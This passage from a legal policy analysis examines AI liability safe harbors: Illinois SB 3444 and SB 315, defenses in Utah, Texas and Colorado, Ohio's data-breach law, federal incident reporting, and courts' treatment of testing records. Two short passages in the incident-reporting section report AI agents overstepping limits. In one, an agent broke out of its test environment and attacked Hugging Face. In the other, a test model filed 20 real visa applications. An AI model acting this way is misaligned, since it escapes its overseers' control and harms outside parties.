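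Drug makers would have a problem too, since they normally rely on a doctor to receive their warnings. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *A New Intermediary* (2025), raises the possibility that AI could fill that role. If a court agreed, a drug maker could meet its duty by warning the AI developer. The developer would then take the doctor's place in the doctrine and answer to patients for what its software failed to tell them.

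## Illinois in 2026: a shield for catastrophic harm and a mandatory audit law

The RISE Act and the learned intermediary doctrine mostly concern injuries to one client or patient at a time. In February 2026, an Illinois senator proposed SB 3444, which would protect AI developers from liability for disasters. The Senate never voted on it. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, a bill from the same session that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year, and gives them no protection from lawsuits in return.

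### The disasters SB 3444 covered

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4. It would have applied to any company that trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

The immunity covered only "critical harms", which had to involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

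Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make nerve gas. The victims can sue the developer for negligence if the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people, but not if it kills or seriously injures 100. Because the developer would escape liability when the harm was more severe, it would have a reason to argue after an attack that the toll was higher.

Unlike SB 315, the bill also didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model that ran sales accounts defrauded thousands of customers of $1 billion in total, its developer could have argued that the frauds together were one critical harm.

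Victims could still have sued the attacker or a careless deployer, because the bill protected only developers. But it did not confine the immunity to negligence claims or private lawsuits, so it might also have blocked a suit by the state attorney general. The only exception was for developers who caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and the bill did not specify who had to prove that.

Two arguments support limiting a shield to catastrophes. Most injured people would keep their legal rights, as they do under the SAFETY Act. Such a shield might also weaken deterrence only a little, because the threat of damages deters poorly once losses exceed everything a company owns.

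But $1 billion is far too low a threshold for that argument. In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly about to raise money at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* A judgment of several billion dollars would hurt such a company without bankrupting it, so the risk of one gives it a good reason to be careful. SB 3444 would have removed that reason and, unlike the SAFETY Act, would not have required the company to carry insurance for the victims.

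### Publication without review

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

The protocol had to summarize the developer's tests, the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, its safeguards, its cybersecurity, and its plans for monitoring the model after release. It also had to explain "whether and how" outside organizations would assess the risks, so a developer could state that none would. The transparency report had to name the model and summarize the test results and what the developer had done about any risks it found.

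The bill set no minimum standard for any of this. A developer could have chosen a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it. A developer could also have met the publishing condition by reporting that its model had given testers useful help with a nerve agent and that it had released the model with a weak filter. Victims could have used that report, however, to argue that the developer was reckless.

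No agency or auditor had the job of reading the documents. A court would probably have been the first to examine them, after a disaster. It would have asked whether the developer had covered each topic and followed its own protocol. The protocol's quality would have mattered only as evidence of recklessness.

Developers could redact trade secrets, "proprietary information" and details that might weaken a model's security. The RISE Act would require a written justification for each redaction, but SB 3444 did not.

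The duty to follow the protocol also applied only "prior to the release". A developer that had promised to watch for users trying to build weapons could apparently have stopped a week after release and kept its immunity, unless a court found that stopping was reckless. A new model needed no documents if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

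### European, federal and out-of-state compliance

A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. That article provides for codes of practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code for general-purpose models in 2025.

A developer could instead sign an agreement with a federal agency and then certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had done so. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models, help it evaluate dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly available models.

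Neither option depended on the results. A developer had to agree to the European requirements, but the bill did not explicitly require it to meet them. A developer would still have qualified if a federal agency had tested its model, found it dangerous and published the finding. A victim might have used the finding to prove recklessness, but only if the developer had known of it in time to act.

The drafting was also careless. A developer that used either option was "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contained both the publishing conditions and the exclusion for reckless and intentional harm. Read literally, the text could have protected even a reckless developer that signed the European code. A court would probably have rejected that reading, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by naming only the publishing conditions instead of the whole subsection.

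A developer could also have complied with the Illinois bill by following another state's substantially similar safety framework. California's SB 53 already required large frontier developers to publish such frameworks, so a developer might have gained immunity in Illinois by obeying California law. Illinois residents would then have given up their right to sue in exchange for documents that were already public.

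The whole Act, including its immunity, would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. The bill did not address claims over disasters that happened before the lapse.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival bill

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, and the sponsor called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this support as a change of tactics for OpenAI, which had mostly fought restrictive bills. In April, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes that statement and one from Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's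 head of state and local government relations, who called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

"All" is an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for smaller disasters and for recklessness. But legal scholars also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually liable regardless of their state of mind, so holding developers liable only for intent or recklessness was a very low standard. Courts have not settled whether AI development counts as highly dangerous, but the bill was lenient even compared with ordinary negligence. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability for AI developers, called near-total protection in exchange for such a weak requirement "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

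Anthropic backed Illinois bill SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish and follow a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. Companies with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would have had to publish child protection plans.

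SB 3261 also set a standard for the content of a safety plan, which SB 3444 did not. It would have required a frontier developer to write a plan that, if it worked, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and would have barred the developer from using or deploying a model that posed such a risk. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its plan, whether the plan was clear enough to check, and whether its redactions were reasonable.

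SB 3261 would have required companies to plan for the risk of a model causing a child's death, injury or severe distress, and to report deaths and injuries. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a frontier developer and $50,000 from a chatbot company. The bill would not have given injured people a new right to sue, although a family could have cited a violation as evidence of negligence. Munis reports that the bill would have made developers liable when a model caused these harms, but its text contains no such rule.

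OpenAI changed its position in May, when the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, quoted by Transformer, that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety and to eventual national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for support.

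This explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbor was nearly the whole bill. SB 3444 required developers to publish the protocol and the report only as conditions for immunity, so without the immunity they would have had no legal reason to produce them.

The Senate repeatedly extended the bill's committee deadline, then returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), records no vote, and BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) lists only one sponsor.

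### The mandate Illinois adopted

On May 11, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the entire text of SB 315 with an AI safety bill. Transformer traces the new text to SB 3261, though the amended bill's title and the agency in charge match those in another proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Akerman, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

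The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 3444, but without that bill's alternative based on cost. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that provides expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without supervision, or escapes human control.

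Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its models from theft and decides whether to deploy them. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection.

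The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must also register with the state. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves roughly a year and a half after the bill's passage to build the auditing expertise the law needs.

### What the auditors check

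The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

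*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that SB 315's audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. SB 315 also dropped SB 3261's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and its requirement that a safety plan be good enough to prevent one. A developer that wants clean audits therefore has some reason to promise little, much the same weakness as in SB 3444. Unlike SB 3444, however, SB 315 requires a developer to keep its promises after release and to have an outsider check every year whether it has.

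The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as it would a private assessor in California. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. These rules were missing from the May version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which would have started audits in 2027. But the May version was otherwise stricter, since it would have required auditors to report every instance of noncompliance they identified, not just material deviations, and let the attorney general see the report with only the redactions federal law required. The final law also lets the developer withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the attorney general's copy.

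A large developer that skips an audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

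### Private lawsuits under SB 315

Only the attorney general can seek the penalties for violating the safety and audit rules. Under Section 25(d), the Act does not create a private right of action, so a person hurt by a model cannot sue a developer merely for failing to hire an auditor.

The Act contains no liability shield. Under section 30, its duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer with a perfect audit can still lose a negligence or product liability case, and a plaintiff can try to use a bad audit as evidence. The Act exempts incident reports and unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, but it does not make them privileged in court.

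Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to a "safe-harbor provision" in the Act. Under this provision, a developer can follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules if the state recognizes that standard as equivalent, with audits at least as rigorous. The term could cause confusion because the provision protects the developer from Illinois penalties for using the federal process, but not from lawsuits by injured people.

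### How much support the shield had

SB 3444 had one sponsor and no recorded vote, and the company that promoted it disowned its central provision within weeks. This is good evidence that the bill was politically weak. But it was also unusually generous to developers, requiring neither outside review nor insurance. Some legislators who ignored it might have accepted a rebuttable presumption for developers that passed a serious audit.

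SB 315 was also easier to support. Edly-Allen presented it as a safeguard against "a preventable catastrophe", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to government safeguards for cars and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. SB 315 followed laws in California and New York, so the largest developers had to change little apart from hiring an auditor.

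Transformer reports that New York's law originally required audits too, until industry opposition led legislators to remove the requirement. In Illinois, two leading developers endorsed compulsory audits without getting any immunity in return. Their support weakens the argument that developers will accept outside scrutiny only if the law protects them from lawsuits, although scrutiny is easier to accept when the penalties are small and the company writes its own standards.

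OpenAI may still want liability protection elsewhere. After the signing, Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, praised the audits in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* because the state would not have to take companies at their word. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says the company wants other states to adopt safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He also wants federal testing to shift the emphasis to preventing harm from "relying primarily on accountability afterward". Neither O'Leary nor Lehane asks for immunity or rules it out in these pieces.

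A catastrophe shield in one state would have taught researchers little about how such a shield affects safety. Developers release the same models nationwide, so there would have been no separate group of Illinois models to compare with the rest. The immunity would also have been incomplete, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack would probably injure people in many states, and courts elsewhere could have applied their own states' laws. SB 3444 would have been most useful to developers as a model for Congress, which could grant the same immunity nationwide.

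## Testing defenses against regulators in Utah, Texas, Colorado and federal policy

The RISE Act and SB 3444 would have protected developers mainly from lawsuits by people their models had injured, and neither has become law. The AI safe harbors that states have adopted are narrower. Utah and Texas each give a company that tests its systems a defense when the state accuses it of breaking an AI statute. Colorado passed a similar defense but replaced the law before it took effect. None of these three state defenses was written to defeat an ordinary negligence or product liability suit.

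### Utah's filed policy

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, regulates mental health chatbots, which use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist. The State of Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) limit what suppliers may do with users' personal information and require certain disclosures. For example, a supplier may not use what someone types to choose which advertisements to show them, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation and go to court, according to Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI*.

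A supplier has an affirmative defense if it writes a safety policy, follows it, files it with the division and keeps records of how it built the chatbot. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* lists some of what the policy must describe: how licensed mental health professionals took part in development, how the supplier regularly tests and reviews the chatbot's performance, and how it prevents discriminatory treatment of users. The testing procedures must aim for a chatbot that poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed professional. The RISE Act and SB 3444 had no such benchmark. But there is no agreed way to measure the risk of therapy, and the supplier doesn't need approval for the policy it files.

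The condition that the supplier follow its policy matters more than the filing. A supplier that promised monthly tests and skipped two could lose the defense. This risk gives suppliers a reason to keep testing after release, but also to promise less frequent tests.

According to Mondaq, the defense applies to violations of HB 452. Parents whose teenager died after a chatbot missed signs of suicidal intent would normally sue for negligence or a design defect, and neither claim depends on that statute. A court would probably require much clearer wording before barring those claims.

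### Texas and the self-discovered violation

Texas rewards a company for finding problems rather than for having a policy. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, and to out-of-state companies whose products Texans use. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as building a system with the intent to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which run from $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. Injured people cannot sue under the Act.

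According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, through testing (including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults), by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal risk review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A company that never discovers the violation therefore has no defense under this provision, even if it fully follows NIST's framework.

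The defense fits awkwardly with the rest of the Act. Most of the prohibitions require intent, and a company usually knows what it intended without testing its model. The defense makes sense mainly when the wrongdoer is someone other than the company itself. Suppose an engineer secretly tunes a hiring tool to reject applicants of one religion, and the company's testers notice the pattern. The state might attribute the engineer's intent to the company, and the defense would then protect the company because its own testing found the problem. The defense would do little in the more common case of a model that is unintentionally dangerous, because that is mostly not a violation of the Act.

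Texas also gives every company a chance to fix a violation, because the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. To benefit, the company must report that it has cured the violation, supply documents that prove it, and change its internal policies to prevent further violations. Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out that this right to cure has no expiry date.

The right to cure weakens the incentive to test. A company that never tests can wait for the attorney general's letter and then fix the violations it describes without paying a penalty. Testing early therefore brings very little legal benefit for violations the company can cure. The self-discovery defense adds protection only when a cure is impossible or comes too late.

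The Act separately protects experiments. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* describes a sandbox program in which companies test AI systems under state supervision. An accepted company can test for up to 36 months, the same limit as the SAFETY Act's award for prototypes. During that time, the attorney general can't pursue it for breaking a rule that the program has waived, but the Texas Act's core prohibitions still apply. Unlike the SAFETY Act's award, a place in the sandbox doesn't cap what the company owes to someone its product hurts.

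### Colorado's stricter version

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, unlawful unequal treatment that results from an AI system. A developer that met the Act's documentation and disclosure duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

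The Act added an affirmative defense that required the company to prove two things. It had to show that it had discovered the violation through red-teaming, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged users to give, and had then cured it. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent. Texas borrowed the list of ways to discover a violation but dropped the requirement to cure it.

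Colorado's text is also the clearest of the three on private suits. The presumption and the defense applied only in enforcement actions by the attorney general, and the Act expressly preserved other claims and remedies. A rejected job applicant could not sue under SB 24-205 but could still sue under existing civil rights law, where the employer's red-team results would not have been a complete defense.

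No company ever used either protection. The legislature first postponed the Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces it with narrower rules on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices and documentation. It drops the general duty of reasonable care, so a presumption of reasonable care would no longer serve a purpose.

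### Why such a defense rewards looking, and how to abuse it

A defense for self-discovered violations reverses the usual incentive not to look for faults that could become evidence, because a company avoids penalties for the violations it finds but may still be penalized for those it misses. The defense covers only the violations that testing reveals, so unlike a defense based on paperwork, it does not reward shallow testing.

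How much a company gains from the defense depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught. For example, a Texas company might think there is a 5% chance its product contains an incurable violation, and a 10% chance that the attorney general would find it. With a maximum penalty of $200,000, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.10 × $200,000, or $1,000. Even a test certain to find the violation would save the company only $1,000 in expected penalties, perhaps enough to pay a red-teamer for a day. If the state counted every affected user as a separate violation, the figure could be thousands of times larger. The defense is therefore worth most where enforcement is already strict, and it will not persuade many companies to test in a state that seldom enforces its law.

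The easiest way to abuse the Texas defense is to find a violation and let it continue, because the defense, read literally, requires only that the company discover the violation. A company could red-team a profitable product, file the results and change nothing. The attorney general would answer that the company's conduct after the discovery was a new, knowing violation. The Act supports that answer by requiring courts to construe it broadly to promote its purposes, which include protecting individuals. But another of its purposes is to advance responsible AI development, which a company could cite for a generous reading of the defense.

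Another weakness is that the Texas text doesn't require a company to find the violation before the state does. A company that receives a letter from the attorney general could then commission a red-team exercise and "discover" the violation the letter describes. Even without the exercise, a customer's email could be enough, because Texas counts feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred. Colorado's version would have counted feedback only if the company had invited it.

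Environmental regulators dealt with these problems long ago. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid the punitive part of a fine, but only if it found the problem before an inspector or plaintiff probably would have, told the agency within 21 days and, in most cases, fixed it within 60. The policy excludes repeat offenders and violations that caused serious harm, and the agency can still recover any profit the company made from the violation. Nearly all of this could go into an AI statute. The disclosure deadline seems the most valuable part, because without it a company can withhold its test results unless the state asks for them.

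However, a disclosure that ends the state's case can also help an injured person sue the company. A lawyer might therefore advise a company not to disclose, even though it would give up the defense.

No court appears to have decided a case on the basis of Utah's or Texas's defense yet. In Texas, this is partly because the law keeps a company out of court if it cures a violation within 60 days.

### Ohio's defense against private suits

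The closest precedent for a defense that works against private plaintiffs is a cybersecurity law, Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018. It gives a business an affirmative defense to tort claims that its failure to take reasonable security measures let hackers steal personal information. The business must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to one of the frameworks the law recognizes, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 standards. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them. When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its program.

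The program doesn't have to be perfect. Ohio adjusts its requirements to the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools, so a dentist's office and a national retailer can qualify with very different programs.

A business that proves the defense wins outright, even if hackers got in through a hole that a more careful company would have closed. But the defense covers only tort claims, so customers can still sue for breach of a contract that promised to protect their data. The business must also prove what its security program looked like at the time of the breach, which usually takes months of evidence gathering and competing expert testimony. Most data breach suits are dismissed or settled before then.

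That is one reason there is so little evidence of the Act's effect. Court rulings don't record when a business settles for less because it could have raised the defense, and businesses adopt security frameworks for many other reasons, including pressure from insurers and customers. Other states have followed Ohio, including Utah in 2021 and Iowa in 2023, but the law's popularity with legislators isn't evidence that it prevents breaches.

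Ohio's approach would transfer to AI only in part. Companies had already used its frameworks for years before the Act, against a fairly well understood problem. The NIST framework that Texas cites is newer and more general. It calls for developers to identify, measure and manage their risks but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable, so a court that treated compliance as a complete defense would let developers set much of their own standard.

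### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

Federal policy moved toward the same bargain in November 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, had begun with threats. In October it told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

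At its November 12 meeting, the task force also discussed how to get critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and energy suppliers, to reveal attacks and security weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences". *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, attributes this account to a statement by an administration spokesperson. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a later account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force argued that existing security standards may be out of date now that AI has made attackers more capable.

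Accounts differ on whom this would protect. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes it as protecting AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, also presents it as relief for AI companies. The think tank's account refers instead to companies affected by AI-driven attacks, which fits the Reuters report and is probably right.

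The difference is large, as an incident from the summer of 2026 shows. An OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the narrower reading, Hugging Face could expect leniency if it told a federal agency about the weakness the agent had exploited. OpenAI would get no leniency for reporting what its agent had done, even though the October order would still require it to disclose this. An AI developer would benefit only as a victim, for instance if someone broke into its servers.

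Even for victims, the recommendation is much weaker than a statute. It asks agencies to hold back but does not require them to, and it does not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing over stolen data. A company deciding whether to report a breach would also want to know what "good faith" means and what happens after the first twelve months.

Congress could offer more durable protection, but an existing federal law that protects companies was itself due to expire in December 2026, according to The Express Tribune. That law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies legal protection for some of the monitoring they do to defend their networks. A Senate proposal would go further and limit both cyber liability and state enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, opposes the proposal in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber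 Liability and State Enforcement*, arguing that it would shelter major technology firms while the rapid spread of AI adds to the threats to people's data.

There is a reasonable case for giving developers some protection for reports too, because mandatory reporting misses important incidents. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had breached, and AI firms that chose to disclose them. Hoefer describes one such disclosure, in which Anthropic reported that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. A company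 that expected to be penalized for reporting this incident might not have disclosed it.

But a defense for developers would have to define which reports count as voluntary. If the October order requires developers to disclose every incident, none of their reports would be voluntary, and a rule modeled on the November recommendation would not protect any of those reports.

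## How courts weigh testing records in suits over AI harm

No AI safe harbor now in force protects developers from ordinary injury suits, so the legal value of a safety test depends on rules that judges developed in cases about tugboats, asbestos and cars. Under those rules, a developer can offer its tests as evidence that it took care, but a plaintiff can also use them to show that the developer knew of a danger. Few AI suits have gone far enough for a court to weigh such evidence. The most informative one so far ended in a 2025 verdict over Tesla's driver-assistance software.

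### Custom and compliance

Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for coal barges lost in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have picked up the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply one, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An AI developer can tell the jury that it tests as much as its competitors, and the plaintiff can respond that they all test too little. That response is more persuasive when a handful of companies set the custom while racing each other to release models.

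Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more. The main exception is that a company is not negligent for omitting a precaution the statute forbids. Some states give compliance more weight. Florida presumes, subject to rebuttal, that a product is not defective if it met government standards meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's SB 813 stays close to the Restatement by making an audit relevant but not conclusive.

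The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would be harsher on developers. According to Leake Andersson, an AI product that broke a safety statute or regulation would automatically count as having inadequate warnings about the risks that rule addresses. Even a developer that had taken "all possible care" could be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product.

### The Hand formula

*United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty of care depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is instead the reduction in probability.

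Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million. That $5 million reduction is more than the price of the test, so skipping it looks negligent. The test would be worth its price if it cut the chance of harm by more than 0.4 percentage points.

This calculation leaves out the cost of acting on the test result. A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on what it finds, and the developer can argue that delaying the release or retraining the model would have cost far more than $2 million. Jurors seldom see the formula, because judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done. But lawyers can still argue in these terms, and a developer that wrote down its estimate of the risk has given the plaintiff a value for P.

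This plaintiff would have to prove causation as well as carelessness, which normally means showing that the test would more likely than not have prevented this harm. A test that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% prevents exactly half of the harms, just short of that standard. The plaintiff would therefore need evidence about the particular failure, or a court willing to relax the proof of causation, as in *Zuchowicz*.

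### Discovery and privilege

Plaintiffs get testing records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In federal court, a party can obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the needs of the case. That can include test results, drafts, staff messages about the results and testimony from former employees. A judge can order the plaintiff to keep trade secrets confidential, but the plaintiff's lawyers and experts usually still see them.

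A company that withholds test records can lose the case for that reason alone. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a crash asked a Florida court to rule against Tesla on that basis. The family alleges that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

Two protections could let a company withhold some testing records. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer for advice because a model gave a tester instructions for suicide, the company can withhold the email, but the engineer must still answer truthfully when the plaintiff's lawyer asks what the model did.

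The work product rule protects documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A routine pre-release evaluation doesn't qualify, and hiring the tester through a law firm may not help. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce an outside investigator's report on a hacker's theft of customer data, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

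Companies have also asked for a privilege for honest self-criticism. Some courts have accepted one, mainly for hospitals reviewing their doctors' mistakes, but federal courts have generally been reluctant. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to extend it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews. The court reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to look for dangers, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

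### Changes made after an injury

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company fixes a problem after someone is hurt, the plaintiff cannot use the fix to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A judge may admit evidence of the fix for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. Without the rule, a developer might hesitate to retrain a dangerous model for fear that jurors would treat the change as an admission of fault.

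The protection covers the repair itself, but many courts refuse to extend it to the tests or investigation that led to the repair. It also applies only to suits over injuries that happened before the repair. If a developer fixes a model in September, the rule doesn't apply in a suit by someone the model hurt in November.

California's rule against using later safety measures to prove fault is narrower still, because the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability claims. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, so families suing in California over earlier deaths could try to use those controls to show what the company could have done sooner.

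### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires an attentive driver. While pressing the accelerator, McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

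The jury heard two product liability claims, for defective design and failure to warn. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two main theories of defect, that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work and that the system did too little to make them pay attention.

Some of the strongest evidence came from Tesla. According to its manual, Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on county roads like this one. Tesla's data also showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. Each one disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive.

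The plaintiffs also sought punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In an order of June 26, 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the request go to the jury. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Bloom reasoned that Tesla had been warned and could have restricted Autopilot, so a jury could find that it had recklessly disregarded human life. She found the evidence sufficient even without Tesla's 2023 recall, a later repair that the company wanted excluded from evidence.

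Tesla relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, decided four months earlier, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom answered that the *Banner* court had apparently seen no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, or that other carmakers had avoided it. In Florida, then, meeting industry standards is a better defense against punitive damages than against compensatory damages, but proof that the company knew of the danger can defeat it.

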